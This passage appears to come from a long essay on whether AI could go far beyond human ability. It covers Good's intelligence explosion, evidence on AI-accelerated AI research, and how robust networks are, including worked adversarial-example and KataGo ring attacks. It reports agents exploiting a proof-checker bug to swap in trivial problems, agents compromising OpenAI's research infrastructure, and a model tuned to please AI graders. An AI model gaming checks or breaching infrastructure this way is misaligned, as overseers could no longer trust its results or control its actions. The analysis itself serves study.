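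The test also can't detect superhuman judgement, because it counts agreement with researchers as correct. A model that was right where the researchers were wrong would lose points. When the researchers scored proposals before any discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which suggests that people aren't very good at this either. Their lead may be real, but it only shows that they are better at predicting other researchers' opinions.

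### Whether success depends on a verifier

The largest gains have come in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, whereas no program can determine which research proposal is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the same contrast in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. Mowshowitz adds that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, as one would expect if its training had relied heavily on such graders.

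Diagnosis and persuasion are harder to check. A doctor can't run a program to confirm a diagnosis, though developers can test and improve a system on old cases with known answers. Persuasion has no right answer, and the models outdid people at it through speed and a great deal of information, neither of which requires a verifier. So a model can outdo people without one. A verifier seems to matter most when the aim is to find something nobody knew, because the model then has to pick out one good attempt from many bad ones.

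Some of the pattern may also come from how people measure success. A proof checker will accept a proof that no mathematician could have found. But where the only test is expert approval, a system that is better than the experts can at best appear to match them. If an AI wrote wiser policy than any government, policy experts might still rate it poorly, and it could take decades to find out whether the experts were right.

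Passing a verifier's check also doesn't show that a result matters. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at reports of security flaws in software, which a researcher can often confirm by making an attack work. For cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much of the internet relies on, most of the additional flaws disclosed in 2026 were credited to AI. But the increase was generally smaller for more serious flaws, and the number of flaws known to have been used in real attacks grew much more slowly than the number discovered. The analysis also found that submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas of mathematics in under a year, but that the value of the extra work was hard to judge.

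## What could carry machines far beyond the human level

A machine's small lead over people is weak evidence that it will gain a large one. Ben Goertzel expected progress to continue past the human level because that level is arbitrary. Biology gives some support for this view, since the human brain has to fit through the birth canal and uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and neither limit applies to a data centre. It would be a strange coincidence if ability stopped improving exactly where those limits left people. But the human level could be arbitrary and still be close to the best possible, as it is in noughts and crosses, where people can already play perfectly.

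"Far" also needs a definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, sets a very high bar for superintelligence. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in at most a tenth of the time. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of skilled work in one year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem. The solution to the Navier-Stokes problem is perhaps a comparable achievement on one problem, but no system of 2026 can meet this bar in virtually every field.

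### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a biological one and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks better, as people think better than chimpanzees, which couldn't follow an algebraic proof even with unlimited time.

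More minds don't always make up for lower quality. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people in a game of chess over the internet, even though they voted on each move with the help of expert advisers. Adding people helps most when they can split the work into parts. Thousands of ordinary engineers can design an airliner, for example, which no genius could do alone.

Copies of a single model have a further weakness, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n copies each estimate a quantity and their errors have variance σ². If the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

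σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies reduce the variance to 55% of a single copy's, and a million copies reduce it only to 50%.

A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans are far more capable. This seems to show that modest changes can produce an enormous gain in quality, but part of the gap comes from culture. A person raised without teachers or books wouldn't invent algebra, and Genewein and colleagues attribute the recent growth of human ability much more to culture than to genes. Brains clearly matter too, since chimpanzees raised by people don't learn algebra. It's hard to say how much of the gap would remain without culture.

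The way current models learn may also be an obstacle to higher quality. A system that learns mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones, a problem that Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper, calls the "abstraction barrier." Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only the science that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would work out general relativity. That seems right, but no person in 1650 could have done it either, and physicists needed more than two centuries of experiments to get there. The barrier, if it exists, would limit how good a single model's ideas could be, but a company could still run the model faster or run more copies of it.

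### Brain and machine in numbers

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which connect to one another at synapses. The table compares the brain with AI models and the chips that run them. The chip figures are the ones used above to estimate the cost of training.

| | Human brain | AI models and chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjustable connections | 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses | 175 billion parameters in GPT-3, a trillion or more in some later models |
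| Rate | About one signal a second from a typical neuron, a few hundred at most | About 2 billion clock cycles a second |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Operations a second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | About 4 × 10¹⁴ per chip |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 1,400 watts per chip, including cooling |

Figures for the brain are uncertain, especially the number of operations a second. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain, and the top of his range is 10,000 times the bottom. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, which would make a brain equivalent to two or three chips.

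Synapses and parameters aren't equivalent, so the first row doesn't show that a trillion-parameter network has to grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 to match a brain. A synapse's strength changes within milliseconds of use and responds to several chemical signals, so describing one synapse would take more than one parameter. But a language model applies the same parameters to every token it reads, whereas the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Much of the brain also does work that a language model doesn't need. About four fifths of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Total neuron count doesn't closely track intelligence across species either. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum.

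Clock rates are just as misleading. Chips don't think two billion times as fast as people, because the brain does a vast number of things at once. It recognises a face in about half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred neural steps in sequence. Output speed is a more realistic comparison. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 75 words a second, which is 30 times the roughly 2.5 words a second that a person speaks. This is far short of Bostrom's factor of 10,000, and a model may have to write thousands of tokens of working to reach a conclusion that a person reaches immediately.

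Machines can also take in far more at once than people can. A language model can read several books in seconds. This may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people communicate so slowly that they must form compact concepts and detailed models of one another. A machine without that limit might not develop such concepts because it might never need them.

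### Copies that pool what they learn

It takes more than a decade to train a surgeon, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A developer can copy a trained network in minutes. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days would occupy about 29,000 chips, which together perform 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the finished model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, it needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 2 × 10¹³ a second to write 100 tokens a second. The chips that trained it could then run

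1.16 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 580,000 copies.

The practical number would probably be several times smaller, because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them. Even so, the first company to train a human-level system this way could have a workforce of about a hundred thousand within days.

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, emphasises that identical networks can learn from different experiences and then share the results by exchanging changes to their weights.

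Two copies of the unit that estimates delivery times both start with a distance weight of 0.5 and a stops weight of 0.2. From its own deliveries, one copy calculates changes of +0.04 to the distance weight and +0.06 to the stops weight, while the other calculates +0.02 and −0.02. Both copies apply the average changes, +0.03 and +0.02, and end up with weights of 0.53 and 0.22. Each has now learned from both sets of deliveries, although it saw only one. Developers already train large networks this way, with thousands of chips working on different pieces of text.

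People can't share knowledge by copying the strengths of their synapses, because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to use language instead, and Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries about 100 bits. A network with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can pass on 16 trillion bits in one exchange. That equals 160 billion sentences, which would take a person about 25,000 years to say at one every five seconds.

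The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of the bits in a weight update are redundant, and a short sentence can teach a lot to someone who already knows the subject. The copies also have to stay similar, because averaging two networks that have drifted far apart usually gives a network worse than either. Companies mostly freeze their models at release, so the millions of conversations a model has don't immediately improve its weights.

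Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn from. For example, a doctor might give a drug only to patients who look strong, but not record how they looked. A network trained on that record could credit the drug with recoveries that were due to the patients' strength. But people learn from incomplete records too, and they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another.

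### Good's intelligence explosion

Copying and speed would multiply whatever ability a system has. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that machines would also improve the ability itself. The argument has five steps.

1. People will build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
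2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Its successor will be a better designer still, and will repeat the process.
5. The result will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good assumes a machine that already far surpasses people, and whether one can be built is a large part of what is in dispute. But a system that only matches people at AI research might be enough, if a company can run a hundred thousand copies of it.

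Few people would dispute that design is an intellectual activity, although making the thing designed also takes factories and experiments. The third step, that a machine better than people at design could design a machine better than itself, has a fairly good justification, because people designed the first such machine. However, an AI system is the work of thousands of researchers, so a machine that is better than any one of them might still be unable to improve on what they achieved together.

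The largest gap in Good's argument is that each machine could be better than the last without an intelligence explosion. If successive machines had abilities of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each would improve on its predecessor, but none would ever reach 2. Good's conclusion depends on how large the improvements are and how long each one takes.

### A model of the feedback

A simple model can combine these two quantities. Let C be the capability of AI systems, measured by how much research they get done in a year, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into AI so far. Suppose that each doubling of E produces r doublings of C, and that AI systems do all the research. Then

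C = E^r, and E grows at the rate C.

E and C both start at 1, so the first doubling of effort takes about a year. The table holds capability constant during each doubling to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Doubling of effort | Effort needed | Capability, r = 2 | Time, r = 2 | Capability, r = 0.5 | Time, r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 4 | 6 months | 1.4 | 17 months |
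| 3rd | 4 | 16 | 3 months | 2 | 24 months |
| 4th | 8 | 64 | 1.5 months | 2.8 | 34 months |
| 5th | 16 | 256 | 3 weeks | 4 | 48 months |

When r is 2, capability rises faster than the effort needed for each doubling of cumulative research, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Five doublings take just under two years and raise capability to 1,024 times its starting level. When r is 0.5, the effort needed grows faster than capability, so the same five doublings take more than eleven years and raise capability less than sixfold. When r is 1, every doubling takes a year, and capability grows exponentially.

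If capability rises continuously, an r of 2 gives E = 1/(1 − t), with t in years. E becomes infinite after one year, which is a "singularity" in the mathematical sense. An r of 0.5 gives C = 1 + t/2, so capability keeps rising in a straight line, but the explosion dies out because the first doubling takes two years, the next four and the third eight.

No real quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to flatten this kind of growth into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows when. In the model, r would fall below 1 as researchers used up the easier improvements. The important question is how much capability would rise before then, and even a few doublings at an r of 2 would make a huge difference.

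r can be above 1 even if research gets harder as a field matures, as happened with computer chips. The number of researchers needed has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, which is a little over four doublings of effort. Over roughly the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. That gives an r of about 5, even though each doubling took more effort than the last. This isn't an estimate for AI, because transistors don't do research. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated in 2025 that r for AI software would start between 0.4 and 3.6, so it could start below or above 1.

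### When experiments set the pace

The model leaves out experiments. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and having more researchers doesn't produce more chips. One way to include this is to replace the growth rate of effort with

C^α × K^(1 − α),

where K is the compute available for experiments and α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of thinking relative to compute. If α is 0.4 and K stays the same, ten times the thinking gives only 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times the progress. Growth now speeds up only if α × r is greater than 1, so r has to exceed 2.5. The explosion at an r of 2 becomes a slowdown.

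In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to try to estimate how far research labour can replace compute. In one version of their model, labour could largely make up for a shortage of compute. In another, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the leading models, it could hardly do so. How far labour can replace compute is probably the largest uncertainty in the argument.

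Better AI researchers could get around some of the shortage, perhaps by choosing experiments more wisely or finding algorithms that let the same chips run more of them. Genewein and colleagues still expect digital researchers to spend time waiting for increasingly large experiments, and point out that new chips have to be made in factories.

Self-improvement also requires a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents picked up the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If the agents had been using scores from that checker to train their successors, the successors might have become better at cheating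 instead of mathematics.

Companies may also deliberately slow the process. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In August it restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, and increased use there offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one kind of research may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

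### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop of experts held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes a disagreement over AI companies' use of AI in their own research. Some observers saw this use as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration were coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Much more evidence is available in late 2026, but it still doesn't settle the disagreement.

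According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI also says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

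But OpenAI's available compute had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, total research labour would be 4.1 times the human amount. With an α of 0.4 and fixed compute, that would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, but the true figure is lower because agents still need so much help. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind its activity figures.

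Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. This seems quite different from the safety report's statement, but the two may be compatible. The News International uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which includes ordinary help with code. Such help could let a company release models more often without making their abilities grow faster. The safety report is better evidence on acceleration because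 it addressed that question directly, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining the company's success. Something may also have changed between the two statements, but a few weeks is a short time for that.

Anthropic has relied partly on asking its own staff. In a LessWrong post from November 2025, wunan quotes the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk on a survey of heavy users at the company. The median respondent reported being about twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.5, and the average was more than three times. Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated. METR (2026) later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate the work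 before fully automating it.

There is good reason to suspect that such surveys overstate AI's benefit. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them about 20% faster. In February, METR (2026) reported that some programmers in a newer study were so reluctant to work without AI that they left out tasks they might have had to do unaided. If people leave out the tasks where AI helps most, such experiments will underestimate its benefit.

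Public competitions avoid both problems, because anyone can check the results. *How much has discovery accelerated?* examined the records set in two such competitions, to train a small language model and an image classifier as efficiently as possible. Some of the record-breaking entries used AI, but neither series of records showed a clear change in slope by August 2026. The analysis calls this something of a puzzle, since researchers had reported impressive results from AI on individual optimisation problems. Good's argument needs AI to find better ways to train AI, and these competitions come close to testing that. However, improvements found inside companies wouldn't appear in the public record.

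In February 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times as fast, but the timing counts against this being the start of a feedback loop. At the beginning of the year, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of agents, and agents didn't work more hours than people until about June. Agents probably didn't start the acceleration, though they may have helped to sustain it.

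Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that benchmarks can't show how much of AI research is automated, because they may not reflect real work or the wider effects of automating it. They propose measurements for companies to track instead. A useful test would be whether capability rises faster than compute and staff can explain over several successive model generations. So far the evidence supports a speed-up in programming and routine experiments, and a smaller, uncertain one in AI research as a whole, but it does not show an r above 1.

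### Routes that don't need an explosion

Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from AGI to superintelligence: continued scaling of compute, models and data; a new approach to AI; recursive self-improvement; and organising many human-level systems into groups. More than one could happen at the same time.

They estimate that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year for the same money, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these factors give

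1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply the effective supply of compute by ten billion. The spending can't grow that fast for so long, for the reasons given above in connection with power and money. But Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a given AI system by a factor of 4 a year. A job that costs $1 billion in compute today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

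Even if no single system ever exceeds the level of a capable person, a company could run millions of them and organise them in ways that aren't possible with people. For instance, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would remove the need for most layers of management. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would not amount to superintelligence.

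Copies of one AI model may gain less from working together than human specialists do. Groups of AI agents in 2026 gain mostly from doing many things at once, and nobody knows how much near-identical models could gain from specialising. Specialisation is very valuable to humans. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. But human specialists bring different knowledge and habits of thought, whereas copies of one model share the same blind spots. Millions of copies would be very good at searching through molecules or checking software for flaws, but they might be much less useful for a problem that needs one new idea, if none of them is likely to have it.

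A new approach to AI is the hardest route to assess, because nobody can extrapolate from current trends to a discovery that hasn't happened. Groups of AI systems seem to need the fewest new assumptions, since systems can already be copied and costs are already falling. But this route still needs human-level systems to begin with, including systems that can keep learning on the job.

### Energy, hard problems and the pace of the world

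The brain runs on about 20 watts, and some people take this as evidence that machines can't go far beyond it. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 1,400 watts performs about 3 × 10¹¹ per joule, so the brain is roughly 175 times as efficient. Across Carlsmith's full range of estimates, the factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 17,000.

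Measuring energy per word of finished work changes the comparison. A person who writes 20 words a minute uses about 60 joules of brain energy per word. The model with 100 billion parameters per token needs about 0.7 joules per token in the best case, or about 1 joule per word. If it also writes 100 tokens of hidden reasoning for each word of its answer, it uses slightly more energy than the brain. Training takes far more energy than a person's education, but every copy of the model benefits from it. The objection is therefore stronger for problems that need a lot of reasoning than for routine work.

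Hinton sees a trade-off between saving energy and being able to copy what has been learned. A brain can save energy by exploiting the quirks of its own cells, but what it learns can't be moved to another brain and is lost when it dies. Digital chips use extra energy to behave identically, which makes copying possible. They also have room to become more energy-efficient. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, while the chip in this example uses about a billion times as much for each operation. An operation involves many bits, so the real margin is smaller, but still very large.

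A more serious objection is that extra thinking sometimes achieves little. Finding the best combination of n yes-or-no choices by trying them all takes 2ⁿ attempts. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 20 more choices, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Genewein and colleagues reply that such limits often matter less than they seem to, because approximations can come close to the best answer. Chess engines are far better than people, even though no machine will ever play provably perfect chess. But good approximations can also leave less for a superintelligence to improve. If a delivery company's software already finds routes within 1% of the shortest possible, no machine can shorten them by more than 1%.

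Prediction has similar limits. In weather forecasting, small errors in measurement grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, measurements that are ten times as accurate extend a forecast by less than a week at the same quality. Measurements a million times as accurate extend it by about 40 days, and in practice by much less, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster. A superintelligence could make better use of the data but couldn't stop small errors from growing.

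Physical processes also limit how fast machines could make progress. Researchers who want to know whether a cancer treatment improves five-year survival have to wait five years. If a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test, instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to seven, making the process only 1.4 times as fast. Machines could help more by replacing experiments with predictions, as AlphaFold did for much of the laboratory work of finding protein shapes. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, although each would still take seven years to test.

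Mathematics needs no laboratory and has no obvious ceiling, so it leaves room for much larger leads over people than medicine or forecasting does.

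## How robust large networks are

A machine can be far better than people on average and still fail where almost anyone would have succeeded. According to the popular claim, the coming networks will be robust, so their performance should hold up under three kinds of difficulty:

- Chance variation: someone runs the system again or words the request differently, or a tool that it relies on briefly fails.
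- Unfamiliar conditions: the system meets situations unlike those in its training.
- An opponent: somebody deliberately searches for inputs that make the system fail.

A good average score doesn't guarantee any of these. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of 100 tasks on average. The steady agent always completes the same 80 and fails the other 20, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Users can learn which tasks to give the steady agent, but the erratic agent will complete a given task five times in a row only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

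An average also covers only the conditions the testers chose. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat professional players, but as Sublime (2024) points out in *The AI Race*, it could at first play only one of the game's three races, and only on familiar maps. Even human beginners can play on a new map.

A system's average score is least informative when the system faces an opponent. A game-playing program that blunders in one position out of 10,000 will score 99.99% on randomly chosen positions, but it will lose every game to an opponent who can always steer play into that position.

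### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that they work because many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the network's output.

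Suppose a single unit decides whether a colour photograph shows a dog. The photograph has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the unit receives about 150,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Each input has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. For one photograph of a cat, the weighted sum is −2, which the unit converts to a 12% probability of a dog.

An attacker now changes every input by 0.004, about one of the 256 brightness levels that a digital image can store. Where the weight is positive the attacker raises the input, and where it is negative the attacker lowers it. Each change adds only 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004 to the total, but together they add

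0.00004 × 150,000 = 6.

The total rises from −2 to 4, and the probability of a dog rises to 98%. In general, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each change, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. With only 100 inputs, the same attack would have moved the total by 0.004.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because about half push the total up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would typically be about 0.00004 × 387 = 0.015. A network can therefore be very robust to random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses changes of the same size.

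An attack on a full network uses backpropagation to find how the loss changes with each pixel instead of each weight, then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, which people could still read after the changes. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

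Adding such examples to the training data cut the error rate to 17.9%, though the network was still very confident when it was wrong. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or more. The researchers compared ordinary classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a false front, because they work well on typical inputs but fail on unusual ones.

The explanation assumes that a network behaves almost like one weighted sum near any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks are much less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions. A large number of inputs is still enough to make a simple system vulnerable, but this can't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

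This weakness isn't inevitable in deep networks, since a large enough one can represent a function that resists small changes to its input. But ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function, and adding parameters doesn't change the training objective.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Go programs seem likely to be robust because the best are far stronger than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

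Researchers trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it. It could query KataGo's network for its likely move in any position but had no access to its weights. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

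The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It needed only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the repaired KataGo, this time with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It also beats KataGo without the repair, as these results show. The search figures are the number of lines of play KataGo explored before each move.

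| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. More search clearly helps against the attack, but no practical amount stops it.

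The adversary is a terrible Go player, and human amateurs beat it. These results don't fit on a single rating scale. The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so the Elo formula would rate it about 620 points higher. That would put it far above KataGo, which is far above every human, including the amateurs who beat the adversary.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

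People could copy the adversary's strategy. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. Other players used the same idea to beat several other leading programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had practised with it, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had found the weakness.

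### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and it again won 47% of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

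Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence at greater length, along with two others. In one, an adversary searched for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, which adapts the network design behind language models to images. Earlier programs all used networks that process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suspected that this made them misjudge large rings.

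| Defence | Against older attacks | Against newly trained attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training from hand-picked positions | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 91% of games at a search of 512; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Won over 95% of games at 256 against the attack it had just trained on | Lost 81% at 512 to one adversary and 42% at 65,536 to another |
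| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% at 512 to the original adversary | Lost 78% at 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version won only 4% when that version searched 4,096 lines, and finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. But that adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used for the program it beat. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. They look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to stop, so someone who has learned to stop one can stop the rest.

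The vision transformer result shows that the older network design is not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that practises against itself always faces an opponent with its own blind spots, so training does not correct them. Training against a varied set of opponents or a much larger collection of attacks might help. These results are for programs from 2022 to 2024, and a network trained on enough attacks might take too much computation for anyone to beat this way.

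KataGo is still superhuman against anyone who plays normally. The attackers had an advantage that nobody has over a human champion, since they could play against an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked. A champion frozen in the same way might have exploitable habits too. But an ordinary amateur has never trained against the ring attack either and still doesn't fall for it, so superhuman skill in Go evidently doesn't include everything that a weak human player knows about the game.

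### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Language models are uneven in a different way, because they can solve problems that defeat experts and then fail at a tedious task. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), became the best-known study of this unevenness.

School mathematics tests are poorly suited to studying how models handle harder problems, because models may have seen the questions in training and researchers cannot increase the difficulty by a measured amount. Researchers at Apple instead used four puzzles, each with one number that sets the difficulty, and checked every move with a simulator.

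- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, with a third peg to help and never a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs take 255 and 10 take 1,023.
- Checker Jumping: swap two rows of counters by sliding and jumping.
- River Crossing: get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
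- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks.

Models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, attempted each puzzle 25 times, as did versions of the same models that answer directly. The direct versions did as well or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 discs.

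Two further results seemed more damaging. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although most were far below their length limit. They also did no better when the prompt gave them a complete method for solving the puzzle, which they only had to carry out.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied within days with three main objections. First, at about ten tokens a move, a solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi takes some 330,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000 to 100,000. Second, River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. Third, when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 15-disc solution, several models got it right nearly every time.

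The objection about River Crossing is correct, and a revised version of the Apple paper leaves out the impossible cases, as well as towers of more than 12 discs. The objection about length explains fewer of the failures than it seems to. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine discs, although their length limits allowed for 12 or 13. Shojaee and colleagues add that in the 10-disc puzzle the models usually made their first mistake within about 100 moves, when they had plenty of room left. The program is also weak evidence, because Lawsen ran few trials and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could have remembered the answer.

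Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time to remove any problem with length. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often got stuck moving discs back and forth.

But the same model had little trouble with most solvable cases of River Crossing. It solved the puzzle for 100 pairs in a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, and for three pairs in a boat for two, where most models had failed in the Apple researchers' tests. It did worst with four and five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

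### Why long tasks go wrong

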